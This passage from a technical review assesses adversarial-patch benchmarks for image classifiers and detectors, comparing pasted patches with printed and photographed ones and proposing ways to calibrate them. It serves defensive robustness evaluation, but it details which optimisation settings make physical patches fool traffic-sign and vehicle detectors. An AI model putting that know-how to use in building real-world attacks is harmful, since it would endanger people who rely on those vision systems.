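| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (Salman et al.) | 43.3% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Best model trained on extra data | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.8% |

SqueezeNet predicted the target class in 31 of the 90 photographs, which would almost never happen by chance. This shows that these patterns can still work after being printed and photographed.

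It supports little beyond that. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the printed patches were less effective than the pasted ones, and suggest print quality or lighting as the reason. Targeted success fell on all three models used to optimise the patches but rose on eight of the other twelve. Many of these differences are tiny in absolute terms, since one photograph accounts for 1.1 percentage points and MobileNet's 2.2% is two photographs.

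The 90 photographs also show only three objects, and photographs of the same object are not independent evidence. One of the other adversarially trained models had 33.3% accuracy without patches, as it would if it always recognised one object and never the other two. Even if a patch worked every time on all three objects, counting each object as one trial would give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. A claim about objects in general would need dozens of objects, with a few photographs of each.

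The printed test has no control patch either. A sticker on a lemon can hide much of the lemon, so it is unclear how much of Inception v3's 59-point drop in accuracy came from the pattern.

### Pose and transfer in one number

The paper defines its scores over the same transformations it uses to optimise the patches, so the scores don't measure the patches' effect at other angles or sizes. The patch's centre also stays within 68 pixels of the image's centre along each axis, so it always falls in a central square that covers 37% of the image. Photographers tend to put the main object there, so these patches probably cover it more often than patches placed anywhere in the image would.

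*ImageNet-Patch* also fixes the patch size at 50 pixels, and its ranking of classifiers may hold only near that size. When Kimhi and colleagues halved the width of one of its patches, a different classifier became the most vulnerable.

The hardest problem is that the benchmark measures two things at once on any new model. MobileNet's 1.7% could mean that the patterns do not transfer to MobileNet at any pose. It could also mean that they transfer well when upright and central but fail at most of the sampled poses. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs four measurements, of which the benchmark supplies one:

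| Patches optimised on | Success upright in the centre | Success at random poses |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet | Not measured | 1.7% |
| MobileNet itself | Not measured | Not measured |

If the existing patches succeeded only 2% of the time when upright in the centre, varying the pose could explain little of their failure, whereas a 40% success rate there would mean that the random poses caused most of the drop in success. The second row shows how vulnerable MobileNet is to an attacker who has its weights. All the patches should have the same optimisation range so that only the source model differs.

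Evidence from another task suggests that transfer between models is often the larger obstacle. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches on models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch optimised on one of them, PIDNet-L, lowered that model's score from 0.8996 to 0.7914. The other models scored about the same with this patch as with random noise.

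Three sweeps would cover the remaining poses: rotation over the full circle, widths from about 25 to 100 pixels, and positions out to the edges of the image. An evaluator should run them first on SqueezeNet, which the attacker used in the optimisation, so that transfer doesn't affect the results. The curves would show how well the patches tolerate changes of pose. The same sweeps on MobileNet would show whether its curves are lower but have the same shape, which would point to transfer, or fall off faster as the pose changes. Every sweep needs random patches at the same poses for comparison.

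### The case for a quick test

Pintor and colleagues present the benchmark as a fast, approximate first test. They acknowledge that attacking a model directly would give a more accurate result and that ten target classes are few. They make a strong argument that the benchmark saves computation, since optimising ten patches for one new model with their settings would take a million forward and backward passes, while running the finished benchmark takes 50,000 forward passes.

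The ready-made patches may also be better than those a hurried evaluator would produce. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) tests a defence that repaints parts of an image, using both *ImageNet-Patch* and patches that its researchers optimised themselves for a smaller dataset. The researchers describe their own patches as less robust.

A high targeted success rate on the benchmark shows that even an attacker without access to the model can control its predictions. A low rate is much weaker evidence of robustness, since an attacker with access might still succeed easily. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weak models and discarding weak defences early.

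ImageNet-Patch is less suitable for the leaderboard that Pintor and colleagues hope to see. Models that process images similarly to AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet would probably score worse than equally vulnerable models that process them differently. Developers could also tune a defence to the ten public patches.

Fine-tuning the existing patches on the model under test would be an option between the quick test and a full attack. Pintor and colleagues suggest in another version of the paper that this could take less computation than starting from random pixels. If a few hundred updates raise the success rate from 2% to 80%, the first score was low because the patches transferred poorly.

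### Running the released code and data

There are two ways to run the benchmark, and they give different tests. The simpler one uses a 4.5-gigabyte archive that Pintor and colleagues released in 2022, which contains photographs with the patches already applied, sorted by target class and true class. Because the patches are part of the image files, every model is tested on the same patch poses. The sample code only converts the files to arrays and normalises them, so an evaluator should not apply the usual resizing and cropping again unless a model needs a different input size.

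The archive's description mentions no file of angles and positions. Such a file would let anyone plot success against rotation from the existing test, which has about 1,100 cases per degree across the ten patches. An evaluator can probably recover the angles and positions by subtracting the original photograph, resized and cropped the same way, from the patched image and finding the corners of the region that changed.

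The sample code that accompanies the archive stops after ten batches of five images, all with the "banana" patch. It draws them in random order without a fixed seed, so a second run uses different images. With 50 images, a success rate of 50% has a confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points. Fifty images are enough to check that the program runs, but a reported score should use all 50,000 files.

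The other route is to paste the patches with the project's code, which an evaluator needs for any sweep. This code draws a new pose each time it loads an image, so two models will face different poses unless the evaluator stores them. The ranges in the instructions from Pintor and colleagues also differ from those in the paper:

| Setting | Paper | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Within 22.5° | Within 45° |
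| Shift | Up to 68 pixels | Up to 20% of the image, or 45 pixels |
| Patch width | 50 pixels | 25 to 50 pixels |

Someone who copied the example would test half the cases at angles outside the optimisation range. If the code samples the scale uniformly, the average patch would cover 2.9% of the image instead of 5%. The success rate would probably be lower than the published rate for the same model, so the model might seem to have improved when only the test had changed.

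### Later uses on newer models

The published scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 127 classifiers were public by 2022, and the three used for optimisation are even older. Later researchers have kept the patches but replaced the models or the poses.

In 2025, Kimhi and colleagues ran part of the missing sweep. They pasted all ten patches at positions across the whole image, at three widths and without rotation. They also tried placing a patch where segmentation software gave its highest confidence score for an object. With the 50-pixel "plate" patch on ResNet-50, this placement changed the label on 46% of the images the model had first classified correctly, compared with 39% at random positions and 32% at the best of four fixed offsets from the centre. Position clearly matters for these patches, but the extra 7 percentage points over random placement may come from covering the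 object.

The dataset stores the predicted class at each position, so an evaluator can also compute targeted success without running a model. The first release contains about 100 million predictions, less than 1% of the about 14.7 billion that a full sweep of 50,000 images would take, so it is worth checking which images it covers.

The most useful recent comparison of architectures comes from Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, who ran the patches on ten classifiers, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. They also tested the patches on images with added noise. The last column below is for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values:

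| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success | Attack success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 46.11% | 77.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 7.04% | 30.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 0.71% | 5.70% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74% | 83.71% | 0.67% | 8.68% |

Kumar and Agarwal used 5,000 images from ImageNet100, a smaller version of the dataset, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Within the table, the transformers lost 2 to 2.4 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 lost almost 22.

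The small losses of ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny show mainly that the ten old patterns, which all come from convolutional networks, transfer badly to them. These results don't show that transformers resist patches, since the patches optimised directly on the transformer DeiT-S, described earlier, fooled it every time.

The noise results are another reason to be cautious about low scores. Noise alone would rarely make a model choose the patch's target class, so the rise from 0.71% to 5.70% on ViT-B/16 suggests that noise makes the patches more effective. ViT-B/16's accuracy also fell from 82.68% with patches to 62.84% with patches and impulse noise, but without a result for noise alone, it is unclear how much of that loss involves the patches.

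Kumar and Agarwal also used the patches to train detectors that decide whether an image contains one. An AdaBoost classifier using features from the VGG16 network was right at least 98% of the time in most of their tests on patches it had seen in training. For unseen patches, features from a vision transformer generalised better. But the unseen patches were the same size as the training patches and were made with the same algorithm and the same three models, so a detector could succeed by learning what this family of patterns looks like. A stricter test would use patches made by another method, at other sizes and angles.

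## How pasted patches compare with photographed ones

Almost all the success rates so far come from patches that software pasted into images. When a patch is printed and photographed, the printer, the scene's lighting, the lens and the camera's processing can each strengthen or weaken its effect. Researchers check how far to trust pasted tests by photographing a printed patch, pasting the same pattern into a matching photograph without one, and comparing the two images. *REAP* measures errors in position and colour, while Yuan and Zhang compare how a classifier responds to the images.

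### Fitting a patch to a real sign

*REAP*, a benchmark released in 2022 and extended in 2023, covers 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs and stores a fitted geometry and lighting for each sign. Software can use these to paste any pattern onto a sign at the right place, size and angle, with about the brightness of a real sticker.

To fit the geometry, a program traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks the four points that a homography needs. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get an affine map. The team checked every fit by hand. The lighting model is simpler:

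$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here P is a pixel value of the patch between 0 and 1, β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th percentile and the 20th. On a shaded sign where these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5, a white patch pixel becomes 0.5 and a black one becomes 0.1. The rule would work badly on an almost entirely white sign, because both percentiles would be close to white and the patch would lose nearly all its contrast.

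To check the method, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then pasted the patch into each photograph without one and measured how far its corners landed from those of the printed patch. The average error, presumably in pixels, was 1.72 when they only shifted and scaled the patch, 1.35 with an affine map and 1.13 with a perspective map. The errors for shifting and scaling also varied nearly three times as much as those for the perspective map, probably because an upright square fits a sign seen from the front but not one seen at an angle.

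Colour was harder to reproduce. The best lighting method left an error of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. These measurements don't show how a detector would respond. A slight change of contrast might affect its output even if a corner error of one pixel did not.

### Simple synthetic tests

Many earlier evaluations used much cruder pictures of signs. To imitate them, *REAP* pasted one computer-drawn sign per class at random places in 2,000 street photographs, rotating it by up to 15°. It compared this test with REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size. In both tests, it set the detection thresholds so that Faster R-CNN missed about 20% of unpatched signs.

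The patches measured 10 by 10 inches. A success means that the detector had found the sign without the patch and then missed or misclassified it:

| Sign | Success on synthetic signs | Success on REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Triangle | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Circle | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Octagon | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Large rectangle | 84.8% | 10.2% |
| Medium rectangle | 50.8% | 34.0% |
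| Average over all 11 classes | 73.1% | 39.2% |

The synthetic test overstated attack success in every class. Success on real signs was 89% of the synthetic figure for small diamonds but only 12% for large rectangles, so no single correction factor would fix the synthetic scores. The ranking also changed, with large rectangles looking easier to attack than medium ones in the synthetic test but harder on real signs.

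The averages also understate the gap for a typical sign because they weight every class equally, although circles make up more than half of the signs. Weighting the classes by their number of signs gives roughly 84% and 32%.

Several differences between the tests contribute to this gap. The synthetic signs have a fixed size and no shadows or obstructions, and the attacker optimised a separate patch for each benchmark. Changing the range of rotations in the synthetic test also moved the success rate by as much as 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

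To separate lighting from geometry, the team rendered finished patches on REAP-S in different ways and measured each detector's mAP, where a lower value means a stronger attack:

| How the test rendered the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective map, fitted lighting | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Affine map, fitted lighting | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| Shift and scale only, fitted lighting | 49.9% | 46.0% |
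| Perspective map, no lighting | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Simplifying the geometry lowered mAP by at most 3.3 points, while leaving out the lighting lowered it by 13.9 and 16.8 points. Without the lighting step, the patch keeps its full range from black to white even on a dim sign, so the detector receives a more vivid pattern than a camera would record. *REAP* estimates that this overstates the success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

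Geometry mattered more for some shapes, such as small diamonds, where shifting and scaling alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 53.3% to 39.1%. Even this crude rendering puts the patch in the right place at about the right size, so the table does not show the effect of ignoring the sign's pose entirely.

### Photographs matched pose by pose

Yuan and Zhang tested whether the model produces the same outputs. They used three traffic signs and four everyday items, such as a laptop and a binder. For each object, they photographed the scene from many sides and built a three-dimensional reconstruction with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can render this cloud from viewpoints that were never photographed.

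The researchers then optimised a patch for one view of each object and added it to the reconstruction. The software recoloured the blobs on the object's surface and added new ones to reproduce the fine pattern, with penalties for changing anything else in the scene or letting the patch float off the surface. Separately, the researchers printed the patch, stuck it on the real object and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's pose and made two artificial versions, one by rendering the reconstruction with the patch in it and the other by rendering the bare scene and pasting the patch on top.

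A vision transformer classified all three versions. The attack was targeted, and the table gives its success rates:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographed | Pasted | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
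| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The gap between pasted and real patches was largest in close, oblique views, where the pasted patch worked about 60% of the time and the real one almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting can keep the pattern nearly frontal, while a patch on a real surface would appear at an angle. *REAP* pastes patches using a homography fitted to the object's corners, which squeezes the pattern as a camera does, so this method might avoid much of the error.

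However, angle cannot be the whole explanation. Turning a patch foreshortens it about equally at any distance, yet the photographed patches succeeded 66.89% of the time at 45° or more between 1 and 3 metres. Bad luck with a few shots is not the explanation either, because a rate of 0.19% requires at least 500 photographs or so. But the two rows may show different objects, and with only seven objects, one difficult scene could dominate a row.

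Pasting could also underestimate a patch's effect. From the front and within a metre, it gave a rate of 50.02% when the real rate was 62.57%. An evaluator therefore can't treat a pasted score as an upper limit on a printed patch's effect.

These errors partly cancel in the total. Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the absolute difference between two success rates. Overall consistency is 93.54% for pasting and 99.30% for reconstruction, but the average across the eight rows is only 81.0% for pasting and 93.7% for reconstruction. Reconstruction is still clearly better, but neither method is as accurate as its overall figure suggests.

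Consistency can be 100% even if a photographed patch and its pasted copy succeed at different poses, because it compares only their overall success rates. If each succeeds at 45 of 100 poses, they might never succeed at the same one, and would then agree only at the ten poses where both fail. An evaluator with matched images should count the poses where the two results agree.

Beyond 3 metres, reconstruction overestimated success by 17 points from the front and 15 at moderate angles, while pasting underestimated it by 11 and 12. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated pose matter more when the object takes up few pixels. They therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

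### What the attacker optimised for

After checking the reconstruction method, Yuan and Zhang ran their nine-parameter sweeps on 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and on the Waymo driving scenes. They made each patch from a single starting view and then moved the camera.

In the CO3D scenes, targeted success was highest near the starting view and fell as the camera turned, moved around the object, changed its distance or zoomed out. Zooming in raised success until enlarging the patch no longer helped or the image lost too much of the surroundings. Rolling the camera had less effect, perhaps partly because the optimisation had included rotations of up to 20°. Round and square patches behaved similarly. In the driving scenes, the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR responded differently to the same camera movements, so detectors with similar results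 at the starting view might still differ at other views.

These patches were specific to their scenes. A patch made for a book in one scene had little effect on a book in another. Across object categories, patches moved to the same kind of object in a new scene succeeded about as often as the classifier chose the target class with no patch. The curves therefore apply to an attacker who knows the scene in advance, not to one who uses a universal patch.

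Yuan and Zhang also varied the strength of the expectation over transformation, with these settings:

| Setting | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses per step | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Rotation | ±5° | ±20° | ±30° |
| Size | 95–105% | 70–125% | 60–140% |
| Shift | 3 pixels | 12 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Perspective distortion | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 95–105% | 75–125% | 65–135% |
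| Lowest resolution | 90% | 60% | 50% |

Patches optimised on the starting view alone almost never worked from other views, and weak variation helped only slightly. Strong variation considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked. Very strong variation did about as well, and was only sometimes slightly better near the starting view. An attacker apparently has to cover the changes that the camera will cause, and gains little from going beyond them. However, the number of poses per step rose with the strength of variation, so some of the gain from weak to strong may come from steadier gradients. Repeating the weak setting with eight poses would show whether it does.

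In a separate comparison, the researchers kept only one kind of variation at a time. Geometric changes alone (cropping, perspective, rotation, shift and scale) gave almost the same curve over viewing angles as the full method. Patches optimised only with blur, noise and compression, or only with lower resolution and coarser colour steps, stayed close to zero at most distances and angles. The full method held up over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, so the other effects were of some use in combination.

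Penalties meant to make patches printable had much less effect. Yuan and Zhang varied the penalties on colours that a printer cannot produce, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the overall strength of the pattern. The penalty on abrupt changes helped slightly at some distances, but none of the three noticeably changed where the patches worked.

### Lighting or geometry

Lighting appears far more important than geometry in *REAP*, but geometry appears essential in Yuan and Zhang's results. The two findings are compatible because *REAP* changed how finished patches were rendered in the test, whereas Yuan and Zhang kept the rendering the same and changed the views used to optimise the patches.

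The comparisons also start from different baselines. In REAP, even the simplest geometry follows the position and size of each sign. Yuan and Zhang's patches without geometric variation were trained at a fixed position and size. Their comparison also has no lighting-only version, and they did not vary the lighting when testing, so they could not have found the effect REAP found.

A smaller experiment in REAP shows that lighting can matter when a patch is rendered but make almost no difference when it is optimised. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs when the attacker made small patches without random colour changes, and between 15.5% and 16.1% with them. The random changes may have been redundant because the optimiser already used real photographs with fitted lighting.

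Evaluators who paste patches should therefore match their lighting to the photograph, however the attacker made them, and evaluators who make patches should vary the pose during optimisation. A fair comparison of the two effects would require optimising patches with and without pose variation, rendering both kinds with and without matched lighting, and testing all four combinations on the same photographs.

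### Photographs in less controlled settings

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took them with their phones in public places, choosing the distances and angles themselves. The patches try to make a detector see an object that is not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The table covers patches tested on the detector they were made for, and a success means that the detector reported the target object at the patch. Small patches fill less than 10% of the image area:

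| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small | Photographed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

Across all sizes, photographed patches succeeded much less often than pasted ones, but they were also smaller. A typical photographed patch filled about 2% of the image, while the pasted ones filled 5–25%. About 94% of the photographed patches counted as small, compared with about a third of the pasted ones. Among small patches, photographed ones did only a few points worse on RetinaNet and SSD, and they did better on Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN result could be partly luck, since it rests on 20 patches, but most of the apparent loss from printing in the targeted results could be due to the patches' smaller size.

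When Braunegg and colleagues counted any detection at the patch as a success, the gap remained even for small patches, at 80% against 41% on Faster R-CNN. Some of these detections may have little to do with the attack. Square patches were often labelled "kites" and round ones "doughnuts", and a brightly coloured sheet of paper might get the same labels without any optimisation. The test had no control patch to check this.

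The photographs could still support a matched comparison. *Segment and Complete* (2021) adds exact outlines and more accurate boxes for the patches in them. An evaluator could use the outlines to paste the digital original of each patch over its own photograph, in the same pose. Any change in the detector's output would then come from printing, lighting and the camera, because size, angle and background would be identical.

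*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that the best placement differed between pasted and photographed tests. Pasted strips around a vehicle lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average, and a pasted patch on the roof lowered it by 72.6%. In photographs of a side street, roof patches lowered it by 66–80%, while strips lowered it by 57% in one condition and 25% in another.

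Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the vehicle, whereas strips on the ground are sensitive to small errors in placement. That is plausible, but the pasted and photographed tests used different measures and did not match the images pose by pose. The paper also credits its table of photographed results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the patches may not be the same. The pasted tests did not all favour the strips either, since the roof patch was slightly stronger by mAP, which fell to 5.98% with the roof patch and 7.46% with the strips.

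In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles. Scale models can stand in for real vehicles because an object's size in a photograph depends on the ratio of its actual size to its distance, so a 1:50 model looks as large as the real vehicle when photographed from one fiftieth of the distance. The models do not reproduce the paint, the weather or the air between a drone and the ground.

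They took 24 pairs of photographs with and without the patch, and 21 of these matched the simulated range of altitudes. None of the 21 attacks succeeded. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The patch failed in all 21 photographed pairs, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate at 13.3%. The photographs are therefore compatible with the simulated rate of 12.1%, and also with a patch that never works. Three more failures would have excluded 12.1% if the trials were independent, but they probably were not, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Treating each pose as one trial raises the upper limit to 35%.

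Shrestha and colleagues also measured how their printer changed colours, by printing and scanning a chart of 216 of them. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised new patches using only colours the printer could produce. In simulation, the effect of this restriction depended on the model. Against DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel of an image, average success rose from 65.5% to 77.5%. Against CLIPSeg, which finds whatever a written prompt describes, it fell from 55.3% to 43.4% for the prompt "a car". An evaluator therefore cannot allow for printing by taking a fixed percentage off the score.

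### Calibrating a pasted benchmark

A pasted benchmark can cover thousands of poses cheaply, while a small photographed sample can show where its results are wrong. An evaluator can combine them as follows:

1. Divide the distances, angles and lighting of the intended deployment into a few bins, and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable in each.
2. Print the adversarial patch and a control patch of the same size. Print and scan a colour chart too, and use the measured colours in the pasted version.
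3. At each pose, keep the camera still and photograph the object bare, with the control patch and with the adversarial patch, within seconds of each other. Lock the exposure unless the deployed camera adjusts its own.
4. Paste both patches into the bare photograph with the benchmark's own code. Fit the geometry and lighting from the bare photograph alone, because the benchmark will have nothing else to fit them from.
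5. Measure the errors in corner position and colour, and correct any obvious faults before looking at success rates.
6. Run the model on every version. In each bin, count the poses where both attacks succeed, where only the pasted or only the photographed one does, and where both fail.
7. Correct the benchmark's score bin by bin. Where the error exceeds the limit from step 1, report the photographed result instead.
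8. Check the corrected score on photographs of objects that played no part in steps 5 to 7.

The correction adds the average difference between photographed and pasted results to the benchmark's score in each bin:

$$\text{corrected score} = \sum_b w_b\left(P_b + \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_b}(r_i - p_i)\right)$$

Here w_b is the share of the deployment that falls in bin b, P_b is the benchmark's success rate in that bin, and n_b is the number of photographed poses in it. At pose i, r_i is 1 if the photographed patch succeeds and 0 if it fails, and p_i is the corresponding value for its pasted copy.

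Yuan and Zhang's results show why each bin needs its own correction. Pasting overestimated success by 6.5 points over all their images. Subtracting 6.5 points from every bin would lower the close frontal estimate from 50.0% to 43.6%, further from the true 62.6%. It would also leave an error of more than 50 points in close views at 45° or more.

Pasted results reduce the number of photographs needed only if they usually agree with photographed results at the same pose. Suppose a single bin has 200 photographed poses and a benchmark of 5,000 pasted cases, all independent. The photographed success rate is 45%, and only the pasted patch succeeds at 8% of the photographed poses, while only the printed one succeeds at 3%. Correcting the benchmark's success rate by the average difference between photographed and pasted results at the 200 poses gives a score with a standard error of 2.4 points. The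 200 photographs alone would give 3.5 points, and about 420 would be needed to reach 2.4 without the benchmark.

If the disagreements rise to 20% and 5%, the standard error of the corrected score becomes 3.4 points, barely lower than with the photographs alone. The benchmark may still help compare models or find weak poses, but it adds almost nothing to the estimate of how often the printed patch works.

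The evaluator should average the differences for each object and compute the standard error from those averages, as with several poses of one image. If printing limits how many patches can be tested, a screen can show many patterns in turn, as in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. But a screen gives off its own light and doesn't test the effects of printing, so at least some of the photographs should show printed patches.

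The correction applies to the patch, model, printer and camera used to measure it. Changing the model may matter as much as changing the printer, since the same printable colours strengthened the attack on DeepLabv3 but weakened it on CLIPSeg. Before reusing a correction after changing the equipment or model, the evaluator can photograph a few dozen new poses and check whether the pasted and printed patches still differ by about the same amount in each bin.
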